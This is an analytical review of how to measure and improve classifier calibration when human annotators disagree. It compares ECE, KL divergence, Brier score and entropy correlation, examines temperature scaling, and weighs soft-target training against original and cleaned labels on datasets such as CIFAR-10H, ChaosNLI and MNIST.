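Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a classifier which predicts exactly how people's votes divide on each input should get a perfect score. It does not get one under ECE against majority votes. The classifier always ranks the majority class first, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. ECE counts the whole difference as error, and the only way to remove it is to be certain about every input.

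On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, an oracle that output the annotators' vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. Its top label always matched the majority label, but its average confidence in that label was 75%, the average share of annotators who chose it. RoBERTa, a language model trained on SNLI's ordinary labels, had an ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it appears better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle's outputs match the annotators' votes exactly.

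The paper's title makes a broader claim than its argument supports, because the problem lies in using the majority vote as the test label. If the test label is instead one annotator's answer, drawn at random, the oracle is right exactly as often as its confidence implies, and its ECE is zero apart from sampling noise. Tao and colleagues use this version and average the ECE over 100 random draws. It still has a weakness common to all measures that average over groups of inputs.

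### One example, five measures

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of three kinds of picture. Annotators all agree on the clear ones, and they split 80–20 or 60–40 on the rest. Three classifiers all choose the majority class every time, with different confidence:

| | Exact | Flat | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on clear pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on 80–20 pictures | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
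| Confidence on 60–40 pictures | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| ECE against majority votes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ECE against a random annotator's label | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence from the vote shares | 0 | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| Brier score against the vote shares | 0 | 0.013 | 0.126 |
| Correlation of entropies | 1 | 0.97 | undefined |

The Certain classifier looks almost perfect when scored against majority votes. Scoring against labels from randomly chosen annotators reveals that its probabilities are wrong, but doesn't reveal the same problem in the Flat classifier. The Flat classifier's confidence of 0.70 is correct on average across the 80–20 and 60–40 pictures, so its ECE is zero, even though it is off by 0.10 on every ambiguous picture. Its accuracy is also the best possible.

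Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this kind of error grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. They split the loss of a probabilistic classifier into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. The Flat classifier's KL divergence is entirely grouping loss. They can estimate only a lower bound on grouping loss from one label per input. With vote shares for each input, we can directly compute the distance to the correct distribution.

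Using soft labels in ECE does not solve the problem. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error* (SMECE, 2026) does this for two classes but still compares by bins, so it would also give the Flat classifier a zero.

### The distribution-based measures by hand

On a 60–40 picture the Flat classifier predicts (0.70, 0.30), which gives

KL = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.023

Brier score = (0.70 − 0.60)² + (0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.020

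The same sums for an 80–20 picture give 0.026 and 0.020, and a clear picture gives zero for both. Averaging over the three kinds of picture gives the 0.016 and 0.013 in the table. KL penalizes the Certain classifier much more than the Brier score does, because on a 60–40 picture that classifier assigns a probability of 0.01 to a class that 40% of people chose.

The entropy correlation starts from the annotators' entropies, which for the three kinds of picture are 0, 0.500 and 0.673, with a mean of 0.391. The Flat classifier's are 0, 0.611 and 0.611, with a mean of 0.407. Multiplying each pair of deviations from the means and adding up gives 0.239, and the sums of squared deviations are 0.244 and 0.249, so

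correlation = 0.239 / √(0.244 × 0.249) = 0.97

That score is misleadingly high for a classifier that can't distinguish an 80–20 label split from a 60–40 one. It comes from separating clear pictures from ambiguous ones, and there is no correlation within the ambiguous ones. The measure also ignores scale, so a classifier with half the right entropy on every input would score 1. It should be reported with KL divergence or the Brier score.

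All of these averages can hide errors in one part of the data. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that a soft version of ECE can look acceptable while the predictions on unanimous inputs are poor. The scores are worth reporting separately for inputs on which people agree and those on which they disagree, as Pavlovic and colleagues do.

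### How many votes the tests need

Scoring a classifier against the fractions of m votes per input, instead of the true class probabilities p, raises its expected Brier score by (1 − ‖p‖²)/m. This increase is the same for every classifier, so comparisons stay fair. Sampling the votes also adds an equal amount to every classifier's expected KL divergence.

Baan and colleagues prefer the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and reference distributions. They call it a proper scoring rule, but that holds only if the reference is the exact distribution. With a single vote on a 60–40 input, the average distance is 0.60 − 0.20q, where q is the predicted probability of the likelier class, so q = 1 scores best. This hardly matters with ChaosNLI's 100 votes, but with one or two votes per input, overconfident predictions score better.

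The entropy correlation needs the most votes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew smaller samples from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per pair and correlated their entropy with that of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 votes, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. A classifier that reproduced the 100-vote distributions perfectly would score only 0.44 in a test with 3 votes per pair.

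Careless votes also distort measurements of ambiguity. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on one-hot labels and found that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images all eight agreed while people disagreed. But they counted an image as disputed if even one of its roughly 51 votes differed from the rest. If each annotator misclicked on 2% of clear images, 64% of those images would have at least one dissenting vote, which matches the share of all images with any disagreement in the study. Cheng and colleagues' count of more than 80% unanimous images presumably rests on a looser standard. Singh and Pakrashi's rank correlations between model entropy and vote entropy, 0.24 to 0.35, are better evidence than the 50.4% figure that such networks are poor at spotting ambiguity, though stray votes surely lower the correlations as well.

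Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a probability can mean either how likely the model is to be right or what share of people would choose a class. ECE against a single label is still a fair test of the first meaning when the question has one right answer that someone knows, such as which digit a writer intended. Baan and colleagues think one set of probabilities can't serve both purposes, since an even split could mean that all answers are plausible or that the model can't tell which one is right. They advise letting the probabilities represent the variation between people and estimating the chance of model error separately.

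### Correcting the confidence after training

Temperature scaling is the obvious alternative to soft targets because it needs no retraining and very little computation. It only fits one temperature T to held-out labels.

Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa with a temperature of 2.0, which they picked on the test data to favor the method. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of predictions very far from the vote shares, but also the number very close to them. For comparison, the vote shares of 20 annotators drawn from the 100 were much closer to the full vote than the network's predictions were, with or without scaling.

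Temperature scaling can improve ECE while moving predictions further from the annotators' labels. For one model in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), it lowered ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised the Jensen–Shannon measure from 0.490 to 0.528.

### Why majority votes give the wrong temperature

Tao and colleagues prove that fitting the temperature T to majority votes biases it downwards, towards overconfidence. Suppose the votes on a two-class input split 60–40 and the network gives the majority class a probability of 0.90, a log-odds of 2.2. The voted label is always the majority class, so the loss on that label keeps falling as T falls, from 0.105 at T = 1 to 0.012 at T = 0.5. If the target is the vote shares instead, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.60, which requires raising T to 5.4.

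The general version follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/T. Setting it to zero, with sums over the held-out inputs, gives

Σ (average logit under the predictions) = Σ (average logit under the targets)

For a voted label, the average on the right is the logit of the voted class, which is the input's largest logit if the network also ranks that class first. Replacing the vote with the annotator distribution then mixes in smaller logits and lowers the right side, so the temperature must rise to lower the left side to match. This argument can fail on inputs where the network disagrees with the majority, so it holds for a dataset only if those inputs don't dominate.

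The three-cluster example, in which temperature scaling raised the error against the true distribution to 9.64%, is an extreme case. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the correction sharpened every prediction. Two other standard methods raised the error about as much when fitted to the votes. Platt scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, gave an error of 9.70%, and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, gave 9.65%. In all three cases the remaining error was mostly in the ambiguous cluster.

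A temperature below 1 means that the network was underconfident relative to the voted labels. Networks trained on real images and text are usually overconfident even relative to those labels. In all eight of Tao and colleagues' larger experiments, temperature scaling on voted labels reduced the calibration error against annotators but did not raise the temperature enough. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to the votes gave T = 2.03, while fitting to the annotator distributions gave T = 3.18.

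### What better targets recover without retraining

Tao and colleagues then changed the labels used for the correction and left the networks as they were. These are their errors, in percent, against randomly drawn annotator labels, for the four experiments with real annotators:

| Correction | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, Vision Transformer | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
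| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| One temperature, voted labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| A temperature per input, voted labels | 4.40 | 4.54 | 11.36 | 13.09 |
| One temperature, one random annotation per input | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| One temperature, annotator distributions | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| A full matrix on the logits, annotator distributions | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
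| One temperature, smoothed voted labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

The choice of labels used to fit a calibration correction matters far more than the correction's complexity. A flexible correction fitted to voted labels did worse than a single temperature. Fitting a single temperature to one random annotation per input removed most of the calibration error. About 250 images were enough to bring the error on CIFAR-10H below 2%.

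The differences among the last four rows mean little on ChaosNLI. The test half has only about 1,550 pairs in 15 bins, so even a classifier that output the exact probabilities would have a calibration error of roughly 2 to 3% from random draws alone.

The method in the last row needs no annotator data. It calculates the average probability the network assigns to classes other than the voted one, smooths every voted label by that amount, and fits the temperature to the smoothed labels. This works if that average is close to the annotators' average disagreement. On one set of skin photographs the two were not close, and the error fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%, compared with 7.10% using the annotator distributions. That test and three others on skin lesions used simulated annotators whose disagreement depended only on the class, so they can't show whether a method identifies which images are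 ambiguous.

The Brier scores improve much less than ECE. Moving from votes to annotator distributions lowers the score from 0.112 to 0.110 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.537 to 0.520 for RoBERTa. Tao and colleagues define this score as the distance from the vote shares, but 0.52 is far too high for that, because always predicting the average vote shares would score about 0.25 on ChaosNLI by Kohli's figures. Tao and colleagues probably scored against sampled labels, which adds the same constant to every method's score and doesn't change the differences between methods.

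### Nine networks and the size of the gap

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured what the wrong labels cost in Brier score. Each network got two temperatures, one fitted to one-hot validation labels and one fitted to annotator distributions on half of the test set. The gap is the difference between the two Brier scores on the other half, averaged over three runs. The three image networks, ResNets of 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10H, had gaps of only 0.002 to 0.003. The six language results were much larger (the gaps come from unrounded scores):

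| Network | ChaosNLI pairs from | Accuracy | Brier score, one-hot labels | Brier score, annotator distributions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SNLI | 74.8% | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 71.2% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 53.4% | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.053 |
| DistilBERT | MNLI | 50.1% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 53.1% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
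| BERT-large | MNLI | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.074 |

The gap is positive in all nine cases, which is nearly guaranteed because one temperature was fitted to the quantity being measured. The size of the gap is more informative, averaging 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, gives the same pattern.

Part of the language gap probably comes from moving to harder inputs rather than from the kind of label. That shift also harms calibration in use, but it is a separate problem. Dogah seems to have fitted the one-hot temperature on ordinary validation data, while ChaosNLI contains only disputed pairs. BERT-large's one-hot temperature for SNLI was about 0.98, which would make no sense if it had been fitted on ChaosNLI, where the network is right on 53% of the pairs. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on ChaosNLI itself, and for DeBERTa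 the temperature for annotator distributions was 1.4 times the one-hot temperature, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in Dogah's language results.

Dogah also reports that the gap grows with network size, but the evidence for this is weak. Dogah sets aside the MNLI pairs, where the gap shrinks, because accuracy of 50–53% is "near chance", although chance on three classes is 33%. On the SNLI pairs, the trend depends on BERT-large, whose accuracy is just as low, and the step from 0.050 to 0.053 is smaller than the variation between runs.

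### What one temperature cannot do

The best single temperature still left Brier scores of 0.14 to 0.27 on the language data. Much of that error would remain at any temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number adds no information about which inputs are ambiguous. With two classes, it divides every gap between logits by T, which keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence. A network that is more confident about a 60–40 picture than about an 80–20 one therefore stays that way at every temperature. Similarly, the Flat classifier could move from 0.70 to 0.60 on all its ambiguous pictures, but not to 0.80 on some and 0.60 on the others. With more classes, the order can shift slightly.

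Kohli found that temperature scaling only slightly improved a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on ChaosNLI's majority labels. KL divergence fell from 0.226 to 0.212, and the entropy correlation rose from 0.487 to 0.491. Kohli also splits the Brier score into parts. Always predicting the average vote shares would score 0.247. Separating inputs with different vote shares lowered the model's score by 0.160, and miscalibrated confidence raised it by 0.033, for a total of about 0.120. Temperature scaling removed 0.005, and even a perfect correction of the confidence could remove only the 0.033, leaving about 0.087.

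Using a separate temperature for each input could in principle reorder the inputs, but Tao and colleagues fitted theirs to voted labels, which don't record ambiguity. Fitting the temperatures to annotator distributions would supply that information, though they could still use only what the trained network's logits contain about each input. Training the network itself on annotator distributions raised Kohli's entropy correlation to 0.643.

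## Comparing soft targets with original and cleaned labels

Replacing a dataset's original labels with annotator distributions makes the targets soft, and it also changes the most likely class wherever most annotators disagree with the original label. If a network trained on the new targets does better, either change could be the reason.

### Three kinds of training label

Suppose a digit's original label is 1, but of six people who look at it, four see a 7 and two see a 1. The training label could then be any of these:

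| Training label | Probability of "1" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 1 | 0 |
| Cleaned label | 0 | 1 |
| Soft target | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A fair experiment trains the same network on each kind of label and scores all three versions on the same test. Comparing the results for original and cleaned labels, which are both one-hot, measures the effect of correcting the class. Comparing the results for cleaned labels and soft targets, which both favour the 7, measures the effect of softness. Without cleaned labels, the experiment measures only the sum of the two effects, which is easy to credit entirely to softness.

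Cleaned labels cost as much as soft targets because both come from the same votes. Anyone who already has the votes mainly needs to know how the two compare. Someone who has only the original labels needs to know the total gain from switching to soft targets, to weigh it against the cost of collecting votes.

### CIFAR-10H without cleaned labels

Peterson and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10H, compared soft targets with the original labels but not with cleaned ones. They trained eight image classifiers on the relabelled images, ten times each, leaving out a different tenth of the images each time. Because CIFAR-10H covers CIFAR-10's test set, they could test on the 50,000 images normally used for training. They also tested on datasets that were progressively less similar to CIFAR-10. The least similar, ImageNet-Far, includes gazelles labelled "deer" and zebras labelled "horse".

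| Test images | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, soft targets | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft targets gave higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy for every network on every test set. The networks trained on them were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

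Peterson and colleagues also tested whether any soft target would work as well. They trained each network on the 50,000 ordinary images, then fine-tuned it on the relabelled ones with several kinds of target. These are the cross-entropies for VGG, one of the eight networks. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set that other researchers drew from the same collection of tiny images as CIFAR-10.

| Fine-tuning targets | Against annotators | Against original labels | On CIFAR-10.1 |
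|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Original labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Original labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average annotator distribution of the class | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Annotator distribution of the image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The class averages give every image in a class the same target. The original label remains the most likely class, so these targets correct no labels, yet they achieve 60% of the improvement in the first column. Corrected labels can explain at most the other 40%. Fine-tuning on soft targets did not lower accuracy, but Peterson and colleagues report no increase either, so for networks with plenty of other training data, the benefit was mainly in the predicted probabilities.

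The lack of a comparison with cleaned labels probably matters little for CIFAR-10H, because Northcutt et al. confirmed few wrong labels in CIFAR-10's test set. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft targets with majority votes for the same images, and soft targets raised accuracy by 1.2 points. That is about the same as Peterson et al.'s gain, but also about as large as the variation between runs. Leaving out cleaned labels would be a more serious problem for a dataset like CIFAR-100, which has many more wrong labels.

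### Relabelled digits

Pavlovic and colleagues trained classifiers on soft targets, original labels and cleaned labels. They used MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of images that a generative network produces by blending two digits. The original targets of Ambiguous-MNIST are the output probabilities of an existing MNIST classifier.

Most MNIST digits are too clear to be useful here, so Pavlovic and colleagues selected images by difficulty. They trained a small network for a few epochs and recorded how confident it was in each image's label and how much that confidence varied. They then sampled easy, hard and ambiguous images, 3,045 from MNIST and 2,484 from Ambiguous-MNIST. Their annotators disagreed on 40% of the sampled MNIST images, but this selection makes that share higher than it would be for MNIST as a whole.

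The 480 annotators, recruited in France, Germany and the United States, saw about 70 images each. For every image they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Pavlovic and colleagues chose this format because people judge options more carefully when they have to answer for each one and are poor at stating numerical probabilities. They excluded anyone who misread one of three clean digits. Each image received between 3 and 10 sets of answers, six on average. The answers showed no notable regional differences, though people in the three countries might have been expected to read a 1 or a 7 differently.

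To compute a soft target, Pavlovic and colleagues count a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, divide each score by the annotator's total, and average over annotators. Suppose three of six annotators say "yes" only to 7, two say "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, and one says "yes" only to 1. The target is then 0.72 for 7 and 0.28 for 1, and the cleaned label is 7. Counting "unsure" as a full 1 gave similar results.

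They trained three small networks six times each: one with a single hidden layer, one with two, and LeNet, an early convolutional network. They kept the networks small so that memorising would not hide the effect of the labels. The table gives accuracy on test images that annotators disagreed about, scored against the annotators' top choice:

| Dataset | Network | Original targets | Cleaned labels | Soft targets | Gain from cleaning | Gain from softness |
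|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 59.8% | 61.5% | 62.4% | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | 60.3% | 60.0% | 64.9% | −0.4 | +4.9 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | One hidden layer | 53.9% | 55.2% | 59.8% | +1.3 | +4.6 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Two hidden layers | 55.3% | 56.0% | 62.3% | +0.7 | +6.3 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | LeNet | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | +4.4 | +4.4 |

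Making the targets soft helped in all six cases, and usually more than cleaning the labels did. This makes sense because disputed images often have no clear class to correct the label to. The MNIST gains are uncertain because the test set has only about 190 disputed images, so LeNet's gain of 2.9 points amounts to five or six images. Repeating the training six times shows how much the networks vary, but not how much the results depend on the choice of test images, which were the same each time.

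The results are different for the Ambiguous-MNIST images on which all annotators agreed. LeNet's accuracy was 77.7% with the original targets, 92.5% with cleaned labels and 96.5% with soft targets. Without the cleaned labels, softness would seem responsible for the whole 18.8-point gain, although 14.8 points came from correcting the class. The other two networks gained 9.0 and 14.0 points from cleaning. On MNIST, whose original labels are reliable, cleaning changed accuracy on undisputed images by less than a point in either direction.

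Soft targets also helped on undisputed images, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on MNIST and 4.0 to 7.1 on Ambiguous-MNIST. Soft targets and cleaned labels are nearly identical for such images, so the gain must come from the disputed images in the training set. Training a network to predict one label with certainty for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 presumably also distorts the boundary for clear digits.

The original targets in Ambiguous-MNIST are already soft, so switching to cleaned labels corrects the class but also removes the softness that came from the classifier. If that softness was useful, the gains from cleaning underestimate the benefit of correcting the class.

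The differences in the probabilities are larger than the differences in accuracy. These are LeNet's distances from the annotators' soft targets on disputed images:

| Dataset | Measure | Original targets | Cleaned labels | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KL divergence | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | Brier score | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.189 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | KL divergence | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
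| Ambiguous-MNIST | Brier score | 0.334 | 0.237 | 0.157 |

A KL divergence of 2.21 is very poor. Giving all ten digits equal probability would score 1.85 on an image where one of six people dissents. On MNIST, cleaning lowered the KL divergence by a quarter but hardly changed the Brier score, probably because it removed a few extreme errors, which KL divergence penalises heavily. Soft targets improved both measures a good deal. On the undisputed MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence was about 0.18 with all three kinds of label, so soft targets did not make its predictions worse on clear digits.

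### Model-generated targets

On about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images, the annotators' top choice differed from the classifier's. LeNet learned the classifier's targets easily. Scored against those targets, it was right on 88.0% of the disputed images, but scored against the annotators it was right on only 56.3%.

Networks trained on the classifier's probabilities were also unsure about different images than people were. Pavlovic and colleagues correlated each network's confidence in an image's label with the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" at least once. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.72 after training on soft targets, −0.38 with cleaned labels and −0.10 with the classifier's probabilities. The −0.72 is inflated because this analysis covers training images and the network had learned from the same annotators' answers. The −0.10 does show that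 the classifier's probabilities contain almost no information about which digits confuse people.

This is one way to generate targets, and a poor one. The classifier was trained on ordinary MNIST, where nearly every digit is clear, and then used to label blends unlike anything in its training data. A teacher trained on many ambiguous digits might do much better.

### Scoring against human judgments

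Human targets have an unfair advantage when people also supply the test labels. If annotators tend to read a certain kind of slanted 7 as a 1, a network trained on their answers learns to do the same and scores higher on the test for it. The comparison between original and human targets on Ambiguous-MNIST has this problem, and its result reverses when the test labels come from the classifier instead.

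MNIST allows an independent check because its original labels record which digit the writer meant. On disputed images, soft targets still did best against those labels for all three networks, by 1.2 to 2.3 points over original labels and 0.9 to 3.9 points over cleaned labels. Cleaned labels did worse than original ones for two of the three. Brier scores against the writers' labels were also best with soft targets. For LeNet, they were 0.425 with original labels, 0.454 with cleaned labels and 0.370 with soft targets. This is the best evidence in the study that soft targets improve the probabilities themselves, because the annotators had no influence on the test.

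Peterson and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs also use labels that their annotators did not supply. On ChaosNLI, Kohli instead trained on the answers of 80 annotators per pair and scored against the other 20. The correlation between the network's entropy and the annotators' entropy was 0.577 after training on soft targets and 0.425 after training on majority votes. This rules out the possibility that the network merely learned the quirks of one sample of votes, but both groups came from the same crowd and would share any labeling habits.

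The digit results may not carry over to photographs. Pavlovic and colleagues tried four networks, including a small Vision Transformer and a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10S, a dataset of 1,000 images labelled with probabilities stated by annotators. Training on the full distributions made the networks' confidence vary less between runs than training on the most likely class, and confidence was lower on images people disagreed about. The experiment measured only behaviour during training, not accuracy or KL divergence on new images. Collins and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10S, found that networks trained on its stated probabilities generalised better and were better calibrated than networks trained on pooled single-class votes, while using fewer annotators. Pooled votes are also soft targets, so this result does not compare soft targets with one-hot labels.

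### Majority votes against vote shares

Singh and colleagues left out the original labels and compared majority votes with annotator distributions on three datasets. CIFAR-10H-Hard is a selection of CIFAR-10H images that includes many disputed ones, and POPQUORN contains texts that people rated for politeness on five levels. They ran each comparison ten times:

| Dataset | Inputs | Annotators per input | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft targets | KL divergence, majority vote | KL divergence, soft targets |
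|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

With soft targets, accuracy was the same on CIFAR-10H-Hard and POPQUORN and 3.6 points higher on ChaosNLI. Soft targets lowered the KL divergence by 32% on CIFAR-10H-Hard, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN. These average 20%, not the 32% that Singh and colleagues report. The correlation between the network's entropy and the annotators' rose on all three datasets, with the largest rise on ChaosNLI, from 0.130 to 0.284.

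They trained only a small classifier on features from a large, frozen pretrained network. This keeps the comparison simple, but the classifier can't learn anything that the features leave out. On ChaosNLI it was right only about half the time.

Kohli's experiment on the same 3,113 pairs suggests that the accuracy gain depended on these weak features. Kohli fine-tuned all of DeBERTa, a language model already trained on language inference. Accuracy was 76.9% with majority votes and 77.8% with soft targets, a difference that was not significant. Soft targets reduced the KL divergence by 40%, from 0.226 to 0.136, three times the relative reduction that Singh and colleagues found on ChaosNLI. With a stronger network, soft targets seem to improve the predicted probabilities more and accuracy less.

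Kohli also included smoothed labels as a fourth kind. The table gives the KL divergence for thirds of the test pairs, sorted by how much annotators disagreed:

| Training labels | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Majority votes, smoothed by 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Majority votes, smoothed by 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
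| Annotator distributions | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing was slightly better than real votes on the most disputed pairs, where people's answers are often close to an even split, but it more than doubled the error on the clearest pairs. No amount of smoothing raised the entropy correlation above 0.489, compared with 0.643 for annotator distributions.

Few votes per input are enough for much of the gain. Kohli trained on samples of the 100 votes and measured how much of the improvement over majority voting each sample size achieved:

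| Votes per pair | Share of the gain in KL divergence | Share of the gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |

Three votes are enough to show that many pairs are ambiguous, which already lowers the network's confidence, but it takes more votes to learn which pairs are the most ambiguous. The pattern was similar on 990 conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. These percentages are somewhat optimistic for a real project, because Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training. They are consistent with the digit study, where six annotators per image were enough for a large drop in KL divergence.

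### Confidence and second choices

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried to make soft targets from even fewer annotators, on average one or two per text, who also stated how confident they were. One dataset has 3,221 tweets, sorted into four classes by attitude to Covid vaccines. The other has 1,480 articles debunking Covid disinformation, sorted into ten classes by topic.

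Wu and colleagues turn these answers into targets much as Collins and colleagues did for CIFAR-10S, except that a second choice, if there is one, gets all the remaining probability.

Wu and colleagues measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. They fine-tuned a language model pretrained on tweets about Covid:

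| Training label | Tweets, F1 | Tweets, ECE | Debunks, F1 | Debunks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| The same, smoothed by 0.1 | 68.8 | 0.167 | 68.8 | 0.096 |
| Soft target from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| With second choices | 74.5 | 0.106 | – | – |
| With annotator reliability | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

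The confidence-weighted vote serves as the cleaned label here. On the tweets, the best soft targets scored 5.0 points higher than majority votes, but 2.9 of those points came from choosing a better one-hot label. On the debunks, the gain was 4.0 points, of which 1.9 came from the better one-hot label. The gains in calibration came much more from the softness of the targets.

Annotators labelled all the test texts with high confidence, and where a text had several annotators, they agreed. The usual ECE is a fair measure for such texts, so the drop from 0.198 to about 0.1 is a real reduction in overconfidence. However, the classifiers were not tested on ambiguous texts. The results also varied a lot between the five splits of the data, so differences of a point or so mean little. Wu and colleagues converted confidence ratings to probabilities on a scale where the lowest rating counts as 0.6,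 which they chose because it gave the best results. A scale that started at 0.1 scored half a point lower on the debunks.

The last row of the table adjusts each annotator's confidence for how often they agree with others. It helped on the tweets and hurt on the debunks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes and the small overlap between annotators. Their formula may also be at fault. Before looking at agreement, it replaces a stated confidence c with

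c / [c + (1 − c)(C − 1)]

where C is the number of classes. A confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 with four classes and only 0.50 with ten. Someone who reports being 90% sure of one topic out of ten has presumably allowed for the other nine already, so the formula counts them twice.

### Disputed posts and emotions

Soft targets don't always help. HateXplain contains social media posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared training on its majority votes with training on soft targets, and found that soft targets gave no significant improvement on any group of disputed posts. The accuracy gap between agreed and disputed posts was 22 points with both kinds of label. A network with a separate output for each annotator was better calibrated, but it had the lowest accuracy on disputed posts, at 54.5%. HateXplain has only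 three labels per post, which give little information about how divided people are, but Kohli's results with three votes suggest that this doesn't fully explain the result. Opinions about offensive language may depend more on the reader than on anything a network can find in the text.

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that one-hot-style (hard) labels gave the best F1, while soft targets produced probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. A text can express several emotions, so each emotion has its own yes-or-no label, which was "yes" if any annotator chose that emotion. If one of three annotators sees anger in a text, the hard target for anger is 1 and the soft target is 0.33, so only the hard target favours "yes". The F1 test uses the same "any annotator" rule as the hard labels. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of softer targets with the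 effect of changing the favoured answer, as a comparison with uncorrected original labels does.

### The studies side by side

The table below compares soft targets with one-hot labels in each study. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and the calibration column lists the one-hot value first, then the soft-target value. A comparison with original labels includes the effect of any corrected classes. This is also true when a teacher model supplies the soft targets, since its top class can differ from a wrong label. Separating the effect of corrected classes from that of soft targets would require training a student on the teacher's top class alone.

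| Study | Source of soft targets | Compared with | Change in accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | About 51 votes per image | Original labels | +1.0 | Cross-entropy 0.7 → 0.5 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, CIFAR-10H | About 51 votes | Majority votes | +1.2 | ECE 0.070 → 0.019 |
| Singh and colleagues, CIFAR-10H-Hard | 50 votes | Majority votes | −0.4 | KL 0.596 → 0.406 |
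| Singh and colleagues, ChaosNLI | 100 votes | Majority votes | +3.6 | KL 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Singh and colleagues, POPQUORN | 6.7 votes | Majority votes | 0.0 | KL 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Kohli, ChaosNLI | 100 votes | Majority votes | +0.9 (not significant) | KL 0.226 → 0.136 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues, disputed MNIST images | About 6 yes/no/unsure answers | Cleaned labels | +0.9 to +4.9 | KL 1.66 → 0.67 (LeNet) |
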